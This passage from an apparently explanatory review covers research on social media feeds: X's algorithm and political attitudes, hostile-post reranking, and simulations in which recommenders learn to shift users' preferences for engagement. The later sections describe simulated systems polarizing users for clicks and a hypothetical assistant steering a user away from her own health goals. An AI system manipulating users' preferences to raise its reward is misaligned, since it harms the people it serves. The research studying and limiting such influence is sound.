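| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

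People who switched the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely than people who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2), and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0). They were also 5.2 points less likely to have cut down their use of X (0.7 to 9.7).

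Those intervals are wide, and most of them come close to zero. A survey with many questions will also produce a few significant differences by chance, so the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current news into a single index, which is better evidence than the result on any one question, including the one about Zelensky. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile.

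Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.017 s.d., also in the conservative direction, a difference well within chance. The sample for this comparison was three times as large, so a lack of data doesn't explain the null result. The P value of 0.453 implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a reversal anywhere near 0.12. The two estimates add up to 0.14, about 2.9 standard errors from the zero expected if switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

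After seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along, as we would expect if the feed had shifted its long-term users years earlier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest because the long-term users had not been randomly assigned to the algorithm in the first place.

The experiment found no significant effect in either direction on partisanship and affective polarization, or on wellbeing. Switching the algorithm on changed an index of partisanship and affective polarization by −0.004 s.d., and the P value implies that the experiment could rule out effects much beyond 0.04. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggested in a statement that opinions on current issues are more malleable than political identities, which may need much longer than a few weeks to shift. Most people have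 probably thought less about Zelensky, for example, than about which party they belong to.

Nearly all of the change seems to have come from Republicans and Independents rather than Democrats, though the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

### What the algorithm promoted and whom users followed

To find out what the two feeds contained, the researchers offered participants extra money to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each tab. In the first survey 784 people ran it, and in the second 599 did. A language model then labelled each post by political leaning and type of account.

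| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm picked far more popular posts, averaging 13,212 likes against 2,781. It also raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents.

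The algorithmic feed's conservative tilt was modest. It still had almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, in a sample that was 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans. The largest political change was a drop in news, from about 27% of posts to 11%. Participants who switched saw more posts from activists and less journalism along with more conservative content, and the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered most.

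The researchers collected the lists of followed accounts for 2,387 participants who had shared their usernames. Switching the algorithm on increased following of conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32) and had no significant effect on following liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching it off did not change following in any of these categories, so people evidently kept following the accounts they already followed.

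Suppose a man who has always used the Following tab switches to For You and sees a popular post by a conservative activist he has never heard of. He likes it and follows her. If he later goes back to the Following tab, he will see her posts there too, because that tab shows posts from the accounts he follows. The algorithm still affects what he sees, even though it no longer ranks his feed, because it helped determine whom he follows.

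Gauthier and colleagues checked this by looking at what participants' chronological feeds would contain at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5), or 60%, higher among people who had switched the algorithm on than among those who had stayed chronological. The share from conservative activists was 6.1 points higher (1.0 to 11.3). As expected, the same comparison before the experiment showed no difference. These figures come from the small group who ran the extension.

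The explanation is plausible, but it combines results from two different groups. One added accounts when the algorithm was switched on, and the other kept theirs when it was switched off. The researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people and ask about their politics at the end. New follows are also unlikely to explain the full change in views. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, while opinion of Zelensky moved by 7.4. Some people who already followed conservatives may have added more, but seeing the posts in the feed probably also contributed.

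If the explanation is right, it may also be why a chronological feed did not change users' political attitudes in Facebook's experiments. A legal right to switch off profiling, like the one in European law, would then do less for long-standing users than for new ones.

### How far the result extends

The effect of switching the algorithm on was measured only among the 24% who had chosen the chronological feed. They were slightly older than the others, more educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to resemble each other on such characteristics. But people who turn down a default setting may also differ in ways that a survey doesn't record, such as a stronger wish for control, and they may react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the asymmetry. Researchers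 can't check by giving the algorithm to the other 76% for the first time, because those users first encountered it years ago.

Compliance is less of a worry. For most of the sample, the researchers relied on self-reports, and 85% said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could see the setting directly for people who ran the extension, and 89% of them were on the assigned feed. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than people who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%), but the results held up under a standard test for bias from dropouts.

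The direction of the effect is specific to one platform at one time. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought X and about a year before he endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work by Huszár and colleagues showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, so the tilt predates Musk's ownership. A feed that promoted both sides equally might push its users further apart politically or have no average effect. X could also have changed its algorithm during the seven-week experiment without the researchers knowing.

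### Moving hostile posts up and down

Changing tabs alters everything about a feed at once. To isolate one factor, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built their own ranking on top of X's in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

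Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the For You feed before it appeared. A language model picked out the political posts and gave each a point for every attitude it expressed from a list of eight that the researchers considered harmful to democracy. These included hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisanship and biased judgement of political facts. A post with at least four points counted as hostile. The extension then rearranged the feed, which took about three seconds for everyone, including the control groups.

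The study ran in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. For the first three days, the extension observed feeds without changing them. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one treatment group and inserted extra ones for another. Each treatment group had its own control group, whose feeds kept X's ranking. The researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts, so the extra ones came from other participants' feeds and matched the recipient's politics.

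Before the changes began, about a tenth of the posts in the average participant's feed were hostile. The first treatment cut exposure to such posts by 91%, and the second raised it by 23%. The researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

| Treatment | Change in warmth, asked within the feed | Change in warmth, asked after the experiment |
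|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) |
| More hostile posts | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Two degrees is a small change. The researchers compare it with about three years of the long-term growth in American affective polarization, but that comparison overstates the result. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how people felt a month later. The estimate's upper and lower limits also allow for an effect of nearly zero or about twice the estimated size.

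The finding is more convincing than those intervals suggest because the effects ran in opposite directions when the treatments did, and the change was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Participants also had little chance to guess the answer the researchers hoped for, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Oddly, adding 23% had about as much effect as removing 91%. The extra posts may have been more striking because they agreed with the reader, or the estimates may be too imprecise to show the difference.

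Changing the feed also briefly affected users' emotions. In surveys shown within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated themselves 5.05 points less angry and 3.68 points less sad on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated themselves angrier and sadder by similar amounts. The survey after the experiment found no such difference.

Piccardi and colleagues found no clear evidence that burying hostile posts would lose a company business. They detected no significant change in time spent, posting, likes or reposts, though some differences could be real but too small for their sample to detect. They also found that hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones, while political posts as a whole attracted more than other posts. Ranking by engagement could therefore show users more hostile posts by showing them more political posts, without favouring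 the most hostile ones.

The experiment included only people who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds contained at least 5% political content. It shows that hostile posts can affect feelings. It would take an audit to determine whether X's own ranking shows people more of these posts than a chronological feed would.

### What users say they want to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports such an audit, carried out in February 2023, when X was still called Twitter. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of them in random order. For each tweet, they reported how the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel,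 and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it attacked the other side and whether it changed how they felt about that side.

The tweets the algorithm chose were more partisan than the chronological ones and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations (s.d.). They expressed more anger (0.47 s.d.) and made readers angrier (0.27 s.d.). Among political tweets, the algorithm's choices expressed 0.75 s.d. more anger. After reading the algorithm's choices, people felt 0.17 s.d. worse about their political opponents and 0.08 s.d. better about their own side. The tweets also made them slightly happier.

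Users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So, at least for political content, the posts that kept people there were not the posts they said they wanted. Defenders of engagement ranking tend to overlook this gap between revealed and stated preferences.

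Milli and colleagues then simulated a different feed. They took each person's roughly twenty tweets, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed didn't significantly improve how readers felt about their opponents.

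People may, on reflection, want to hear less from those they disagree with, so asking users what they want may not fix the feed. However, the test was a difficult one for this approach, because half the pool consisted of tweets the engagement algorithm had already chosen, and there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to pick. In a variant, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by preferring those without hostility, which greatly reduced attacks on the other side without narrowing the range of views. A company with thousands of candidate posts could probably do even better.

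The audit covered a single point in time, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a newer audit of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They asked participants about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts. They then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

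Posts from accounts that users followed broadly matched the users' own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that the algorithm promoted had a slightly negative correlation with users' own, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was just above zero. This fits the conservative tilt that Gauthier and colleagues measured a year earlier using quite different methods. Epstein and colleagues did not test whether anyone's opinions changed.

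The researchers suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost things that match their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that didn't, presumably because they were arguing. If the system weights replies heavily, a user who argues with a post will see more posts they disagree with. The evidence is thin, as the researchers had only 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. They say the idea still needs a causal test.

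### Why hostility changed in some studies and not others

Milli and colleagues found that the posts chosen by the algorithm made people feel worse about their political opponents. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts had the same effect. But in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, using the algorithmic feed for seven weeks had no detectable effect on affective polarization.

| Study | What the researchers compared | When they asked | Feelings about the other side | Views on policy and news |
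|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithmic and chronological feeds | After about seven weeks | No detectable change | More conservative after switching on |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More, fewer or the usual number of hostile posts | During the week and the day after | Two to three degrees | Not tested |
| Milli and colleagues | Tweets from the two feeds, one at a time | Straight after each tweet | 0.17 s.d. worse after the algorithm's tweets | Not tested |

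Timing explains some of this. Milli and colleagues asked for a reaction to a particular tweet, and someone can feel worse about Republicans after reading an ugly one but forget it within hours. The anger in the extension experiment faded in this way, but the experiment's effect on warmth lasted at least until the next day, so timing can't be the only reason.

The size of the change in the feed probably matters more. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine in ten hostile posts and left the rest of the feed alone, whereas someone who switches from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one gets a somewhat more hostile selection, more entertainment and less news. The studies also differed in their measures and timing. Gauthier and colleagues combined feelings about the parties with party loyalty in one index, which might hide a small change in warmth, and ran their experiment in the summer before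 an election year rather than in the middle of a campaign.

The most likely explanation is that hostile posts do make people feel colder towards the other side, but X's algorithm in 2023 didn't add enough of them to have a measurable effect after seven weeks. Opinions about Zelensky or the Trump investigations were easier to change because they depended more on what people had recently heard. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, though one that gave new users the algorithm and measured both feelings and opinions every week would come close.

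### X's ranking since 2023

All of these studies describe a ranking system that X has since rebuilt. Milli and colleagues report that in April 2023 it used predictions of ten kinds of engagement. Epstein and colleagues cite replies being weighted up to 27 times as heavily as likes. The blog helloai describes the system as many services, built up by different teams over a decade, with hundreds of signals that engineers had defined by hand.

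In January 2026 Musk promised to publish the code of a new algorithm within a week and to update it every month, the trade site PPC Land reported. The new system is a single large model based on Grok, the company's chatbot. It predicts engagement from each user's history, and X states in its documentation that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature". The final score is still a weighted sum of predicted actions.

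In July X began giving priority to posts from mutual followers (Hutchinson 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). It also began ranking replies higher when they come from people a user already follows (Moon 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). Giving followed accounts more weight could in principle prolong the effect that Gauthier and colleagues describe, since the algorithm helped users choose those accounts. But a boost limited to mutual followers mostly helps friends, because prominent activists rarely follow ordinary users back. In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two more changes, meant to reduce the system's reliance on likes, reposts and replies.

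Publishing the code of X's algorithm hasn't made political bias easier to find. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann calls the release less transparent than it might seem. He says earlier versions revealed preferences for Musk's own posts and measurements favouring Republican posts over Democratic ones. In the new system, the model could have learned any such preference from users' behaviour, and a reader of the code would not see it.

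Even X's written rules can be hard to confirm. Mick found that the code X released in early December 2026 checks the top 200 candidate posts for a label marking attempts to fish for replies. According to X, predicted replies don't count towards the ranking of a post with that label. This might weaken the incentive to provoke people, but the public code doesn't include the final switch that would activate the rule, so Mick can't tell whether it is on. An outsider would have to repeat the experiments to learn how the feed now affects its users' politics.

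## Recommenders that gain by changing what users want

In the experiment on X, people who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with somewhat different political opinions. The study doesn't suggest that X profited from the new opinions, or that anyone had trained the feed to produce them. But a recommender could learn to cause a preference shift, a change in what its users want, because people with the new preferences are worth more to the company. Several teams have made this happen in simulations, but there is much less evidence from real platforms.

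### When changing the user pays

Suppose a video app can show a new user either varied content or only clips of car crashes. He would watch the varied content for 6 minutes a session. He would watch the crash clips for 4 minutes a session at first, but after four sessions he would come to like them and watch for 9 minutes a session from then on.

| Sessions so far | Total minutes, varied content | Total minutes, crash clips |
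|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 16 |
| 5 | 30 | 25 |
| 6 | 36 | 34 |
| 7 | 42 | 43 |
| 10 | 60 | 70 |

By changing his tastes, the app loses 5 minutes over five sessions but gains 10 over ten. The change produces a net gain from the seventh session onward, so an app that optimizes over only five sessions should leave his tastes alone.

Computer scientists call this a sequential decision problem. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the action also affects the next state. Here the action is the choice of content, the reward is minutes watched, and the horizon is the number of sessions over which the system tries to maximize total minutes watched. The state includes the man's tastes, which the system can't observe directly but can partly infer from what he has watched. Reinforcement learning trains software on such problems by trial and error. The software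 needs no concept of taste, because it only has to learn that sessions of crash clips tend to come before long sessions.

Many such systems have no fixed horizon and instead discount the future, multiplying the value of each session by a factor γ for every session they have to wait. The app loses 2 minutes in each of the first four sessions and gains 3 in every later one, so changing the man pays if

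3γ⁴ / (1 − γ) > 2(1 − γ⁴) / (1 − γ), which simplifies to γ⁴ > 0.4.

That makes γ about 0.80. If the app values each session at more than 80% of the one before, it should change him.

An app doesn't always gain by changing a user's tastes. It would gain nothing if the crash clips drove the man away, or if he never watched them for more than 6 minutes. But *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives plausible reasons why some tastes would be worth more than others. A platform may have more content to satisfy them, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Neither reason requires the new taste to be bad, so an app could also profit from getting someone hooked on chess.

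### Software that found the opportunity

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define "user tampering" as a recommender manipulating people's opinions to increase their long-term engagement. Their causal diagram contains a path from a recommendation through the user's interests to later rewards, so a system can have an incentive to tamper, though it may never learn to. They say a system actually exploits tampering if, after the same training, it makes some recommendation that it wouldn't have made in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This test is meant to separate a recommender that changes people because doing so increases its reward from one that changes them incidentally.

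They then simulated a small news service. The software made 30 recommendations in a row to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "moderate left" user started with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, 25% on a centrist one and 10% on a right-wing one. Based on research on social media users, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, so seeing these articles gradually raised a user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, to a maximum of 75%.

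The software learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. It then recommended mostly articles from the opposing side, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it switched to the user's own side and got the extra clicks. It didn't use this strategy on centrists, whom it couldn't polarize, but it did use it on partisan users who had not appeared in training.

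A standard learning method can evidently find such a strategy without being told to. This doesn't show that the strategy would work on people, because the researchers built in the polarizing effect that the software found. In Facebook's 2020 experiment, showing people more content from the other political side produced no detectable change in polarization.

A crude program that recommended at random for the first ten rounds, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as much reward as the tampering software. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept leading to tampering even though a mostly harmless policy was available. The result is also somewhat reassuring because, in this simulation at least, a company could have avoided tampering with little loss of reward.

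Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that a recommender can learn to change its users even when it is trained only on their next action. Such short-sighted training is an obvious precaution against a recommender changing users for later gain, but it only hides the incentive from the recommender, and another part of the training process may reveal it.

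Their simplest demonstration is a game in which a player repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a whole point in the next. A learner that optimizes only for the current round should defect, and learners trained with a basic method did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, compares their scores at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings slightly. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each one still learned only from the current round, but those that happened to cooperate tended to have better scores at each comparison, so the outer loop copied them.

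Krueger and colleagues got a similar result in a simulated news service whose software learned to predict clicks. Showing users a topic made them more interested in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Adding the outer loop made the predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. This extra shift appeared only with learners that got more than about 60% of their predictions right. The researchers also tried rotating learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices. This worked well in the simple games but not in the news service.

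### Estimating a shift before release

Carroll and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that companies should estimate how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. Their method trains a neural network on a company's existing records of which items users saw and which they chose. The network learns to estimate a user's current preferences and how they change in response to recommendations. This requires the company to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. The company can then simulate users with the unreleased recommender and see how their preferences change.

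Someone still has to decide whether those users have ended up somewhere bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining a good preference shift. Instead they pick a few "safe shifts" that they more or less trust, and treat a large departure from them as a warning. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if recommendations were random, which serves as a rough substitute for having no recommender. They measure the departure by looking at the items a user chose and comparing their value under the user's actual preferences with their value under the safe ones:

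departure = sum over all steps of (value under actual preferences − value under safe preferences)

In each of the last six of the ten sessions, the man in the example watches crash clips for 9 minutes, instead of the 4 he would have watched with his original tastes. The total departure from his original preferences is therefore 6 × 5 = 30 minutes.

Carroll and colleagues also build this into training. The recommender maximizes engagement plus a weighted value for each kind of safe preference, so it gains less from items that only the altered user would want. Suppose the app adds the value under the man's original tastes, with weight ν. Over n sessions, changing him now pays only if

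3n − 20 > 2νn.

With a weight of 1, the break-even point moves from the seventh session to the twenty-first. With a weight of 1.5 or more, changing him never breaks even. If the penalty is too small, the app still gains by changing him, but only when it optimizes over more sessions.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The table gives average totals over a simulated run.

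| Recommender | Engagement | Value under original preferences | Value under preferences formed by random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving nearly all users' tastes to one region, where their choices were easier to predict. Judged by users' original preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty kept users much closer to both kinds of safe preference, but it reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%. The paper describes the loss in engagement as slight, but few companies would accept a 30% loss voluntarily.

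Those results assume that the designers know exactly how users' preferences change. When the researchers trained the penalized recommender on their learned model instead, it did almost as well. The model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It overestimated the total score of the unpenalized recommender trained this way, at 7.17 across the three measures when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the penalized recommender higher, but a company relying on it would have underestimated the problem.

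The simulated users behaved according to an economic theory that people drift towards preferences that are convenient to have, and the researchers chose a setting where manipulation would benefit the recommender. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real people are more complicated and that the method might need much more data to capture how they change. Random recommendations are also an odd standard for how preferences would develop naturally, because nobody forms their tastes by sampling a catalogue at random.

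### Whose preferences count when they change

Penalizing a shift assumes that the user's earlier preferences deserve some weight. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask how much weight they deserve. They extend the usual decision problem so that the way a person evaluates outcomes can change over time, partly because of what the system does. The designer then has to choose which version of the person should evaluate the outcomes. In the crash-clip example, three reasonable choices give different scores over ten sessions.

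| Tastes that judge every session | Varied content | Crash clips |
|---|---|---|
| The tastes he has at the time | 60 | 70 |
| The tastes he started with | 60 | 40 |
| The tastes he ends up with | 60 | 90 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning on engagement implicitly judges each outcome by what the user wants at that moment, because that is what each click reflects. They illustrate the danger with Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially hates being shown conspiracy content, so the system earns −100. Once converted, he likes it, and the system earns +100 for each further step. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the system earns the most reward by converting him.

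A system that defers to people's original preferences can lock them in. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and never let him recover. People often change for good reasons, but such a system has no incentive to help them. A system that optimizes for people's final preferences can instead gain by changing what they want. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied in the end than encouraging better habits would, so the assistant does that. Alice ends up happy eating fast food, which would have horrified her earlier self.

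Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. The mathematics can't always resolve the ambiguity, because someone could retell Bob's story with the same numbers and make the influence look desirable, for instance by replacing the conspiracies with something worth learning to like. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One cautious objective accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences, and in many situations doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

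This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a formula for the ideal recommender, and it applies equally to chatbots that learn from users' approval. People can still criticize particular recommenders without solving it. Carroll and colleagues point out that humans help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. If a man didn't want crash clips before he saw them and later wishes he never had, his earlier and later preferences agree.

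### How far ahead real recommenders look

Most of the ranking systems described so far, including X's, predict what a user will do next, as did the system at the large Chinese video platform in the field experiment discussed below. Such systems don't plan to change anyone's tastes, which is a good reason not to read the simulations as descriptions of today's feeds.

However, some companies have trained recommenders over longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that interest in reinforcement learning for recommendation had risen dramatically, and that work by YouTube, Meta and others had led to significant gains in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that Facebook had begun to integrate such systems, citing Facebook papers on a general reinforcement-learning platform and on controlling how often it delivers a product. These reports establish that companies have used the technique,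 but not how many sessions ahead the systems optimized, how much of an ordinary feed they controlled, or whether they changed anyone's preferences.

Company experiments could also act as an outer loop. Suppose a company tries two versions of its ranking formula for a month and keeps the one whose users come back more often. Neither version plans ahead, but the comparison could favour whichever one happens to give users more profitable tastes. Repeated over years, such tests could have roughly the same effect as population-based training had in the simulations. Companies such as Twitter have compared feeds on engagement.

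Whether such tests select for changed preferences depends on how long the tests run. A test that stopped after five sessions would reject the crash clips. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) say in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that standard tests typically measure direct, short-term responses, which would weaken the effect. Krueger and colleagues studied toy environments rather than any company's tests, so their work shows that such selection is possible, but not that it happens at Facebook or TikTok.

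### What researchers have observed on real platforms

So far, all the evidence that recommenders learn to change tastes for gain comes from simulations, whose designers decided how content would affect users. On real platforms, researchers can observe what people see, click and rate, but not what they prefer, and a taste the recommender created can leave the same record as one it discovered.

One attempt to get around this uses Barrier-to-Exit, a measure Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) introduced in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*. It is meant to capture how much effort a user must make before a system recognizes that their preferences have changed. For films, Rakova and Chowdhury add up a person's ratings in a category over a period, weighting each rating by how well the film fits the category. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) applies the measure to a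 large set of Amazon book ratings to test whether the company's recommender has made it harder over time for people to change their preferences.

Even a clear upward trend in this measure would be weak evidence that it has. Imagine two readers who are moving from thrillers to history. One gives four stars to two more thrillers, for a score of 8, and the other gives four stars to ten more, for a score of 40. The second reader may have faced more persistent recommendations, but may also just read faster or still enjoy thrillers. The score is based only on what people rated, not on what Amazon showed them, and there is no comparison group without recommendations. The study also calculates the barrier only for people who changed their preferences, so it would miss anyone the recommender kept in one category for good.

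Luo and colleagues have much stronger evidence on a different question. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to discourage late-night use by recruiting 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received one of the videos, compared with 2% of the second.

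The campaign backfired. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use remained roughly 1% higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. The published standard errors were calculated as if each user's days were independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. But even if a user's eight days counted as a single observation, the effects in the campaign week would be much larger than chance alone would plausibly produce.

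Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. It had been showing some users little celebrity content, so it had little data on whether they liked it. The campaign made it show them more, users responded, and it adjusted their feeds. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in users' feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group, or about 4.1 videos in every hundred instead of 3.9. The share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. In general, categories popular with fans of celebrity content gained the most. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking boost didn't affect, stayed the same.

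Some details fit this explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than gaming or anime. Luo and colleagues also report that the recommended share of celebrity videos rose most among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of them, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Treated users spent more time on the app late at night, which could account for part of the change if late-night feeds have more gaming videos anyway. The estimates also imply that late-night use nearly doubled among people who received a reminder only because of the boost. That is a surprisingly large effect for one clip of less than thirty seconds, and it would be good to see another platform repeat the experiment.

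If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender discovered existing tastes more than it created new ones. The experiment still matters to anyone worried about preference shifts because it suggests that a brief change in what people see can alter a feed for weeks. It also shows how an ordinary recommender can defeat a company's stated purpose without planning anything. But users also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown in almost every category, and the data can't show whether the recommender had got better at matching their tastes or their tastes had changed.

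Studies disagree about whether recommenders narrow people's tastes. Some of those reviewed by Luo and colleagues find that recommenders concentrate attention on popular products and narrow users' interests, while others find that they help people discover obscure products. Recent field experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on the design. Some of the evidence for narrowing comes from simulations, including a frequently cited 2018 study by Chaney and colleagues. People may also watch a narrower range of things without their tastes changing. Someone who watches only cookery videos because the app offers little else may still be interested in other subjects.

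The X experiment is in some ways better evidence of a preference shift than any of these studies, because it compared the stated opinions of randomly assigned groups. But it didn't test whether X's system had learned to change those opinions because doing so served its training objective.

### Limiting a system's influence

Users may be able to resist some of this themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a person who clicks less whenever their opinion has drifted too far from where it started. In the model, this limits the drift better than clicking at a constant rate. But the result relies on the assumptions that users notice they have drifted and that their opinions return towards a starting point when they stop clicking. If the recommendations and the opinions of the user's friends stay far enough from that starting point, the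 user eventually stops clicking altogether, which is close to giving up the service.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose "bounded influence", which limits how far a system can shift users' preferences relative to a baseline. The designer first chooses the baseline, which might be minimal intervention or, for educational software, a human tutor. At each step, the designer estimates the average preferences that would result from the system and from the baseline, and measures the distance between them. The system must keep this distance below a maximum at every step, and keep the sum of the distances within a fixed limit.

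A firm limit rules out large preference shifts however much the company would gain from them. With a penalty, like the one Carroll and colleagues tested in 2022, enough extra engagement can still make a large shift worthwhile, as it did for the crash clips after twenty sessions. A limit also lets designers restrict large shifts without first deciding which of a person's preferences are the right ones.

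The formula needs work, though. It averages preferences before comparing them, so opposite shifts can cancel out. A system equally likely to push someone to the far left or the far right could pass because the average might not move. Comparing the whole distribution of possible outcomes would fix this. Kanwal and Tran also intend the limit at each step to control the speed of change, but it restricts the total distance from the baseline, so it allows a sudden jump within the limit and forbids a slow drift beyond it. And because the budget adds up the distance at every step, a lasting change keeps using it up. Someone who discovers jazz through a feed and loves it for years would count as more and more heavily influenced.

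Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open the harder questions of which baseline to use, how to measure distance between preferences, and how large the budget should be. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor standard when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, since helping that person might require a large shift. Regulators will have similar trouble choosing a baseline.

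Large platforms could still try a modest version by keeping a random group of users on a simpler feed for a year or more, then comparing what the two groups watch, whom they follow and what they say they want. The sleep-reminder experiment shows that a platform can detect changes of a few per cent in this way. The comparison would probably understate the recommender's influence, because the control group would share a catalogue, and perhaps parts of a model, with everyone else. The test also couldn't undo earlier changes, so new users would be best to include.

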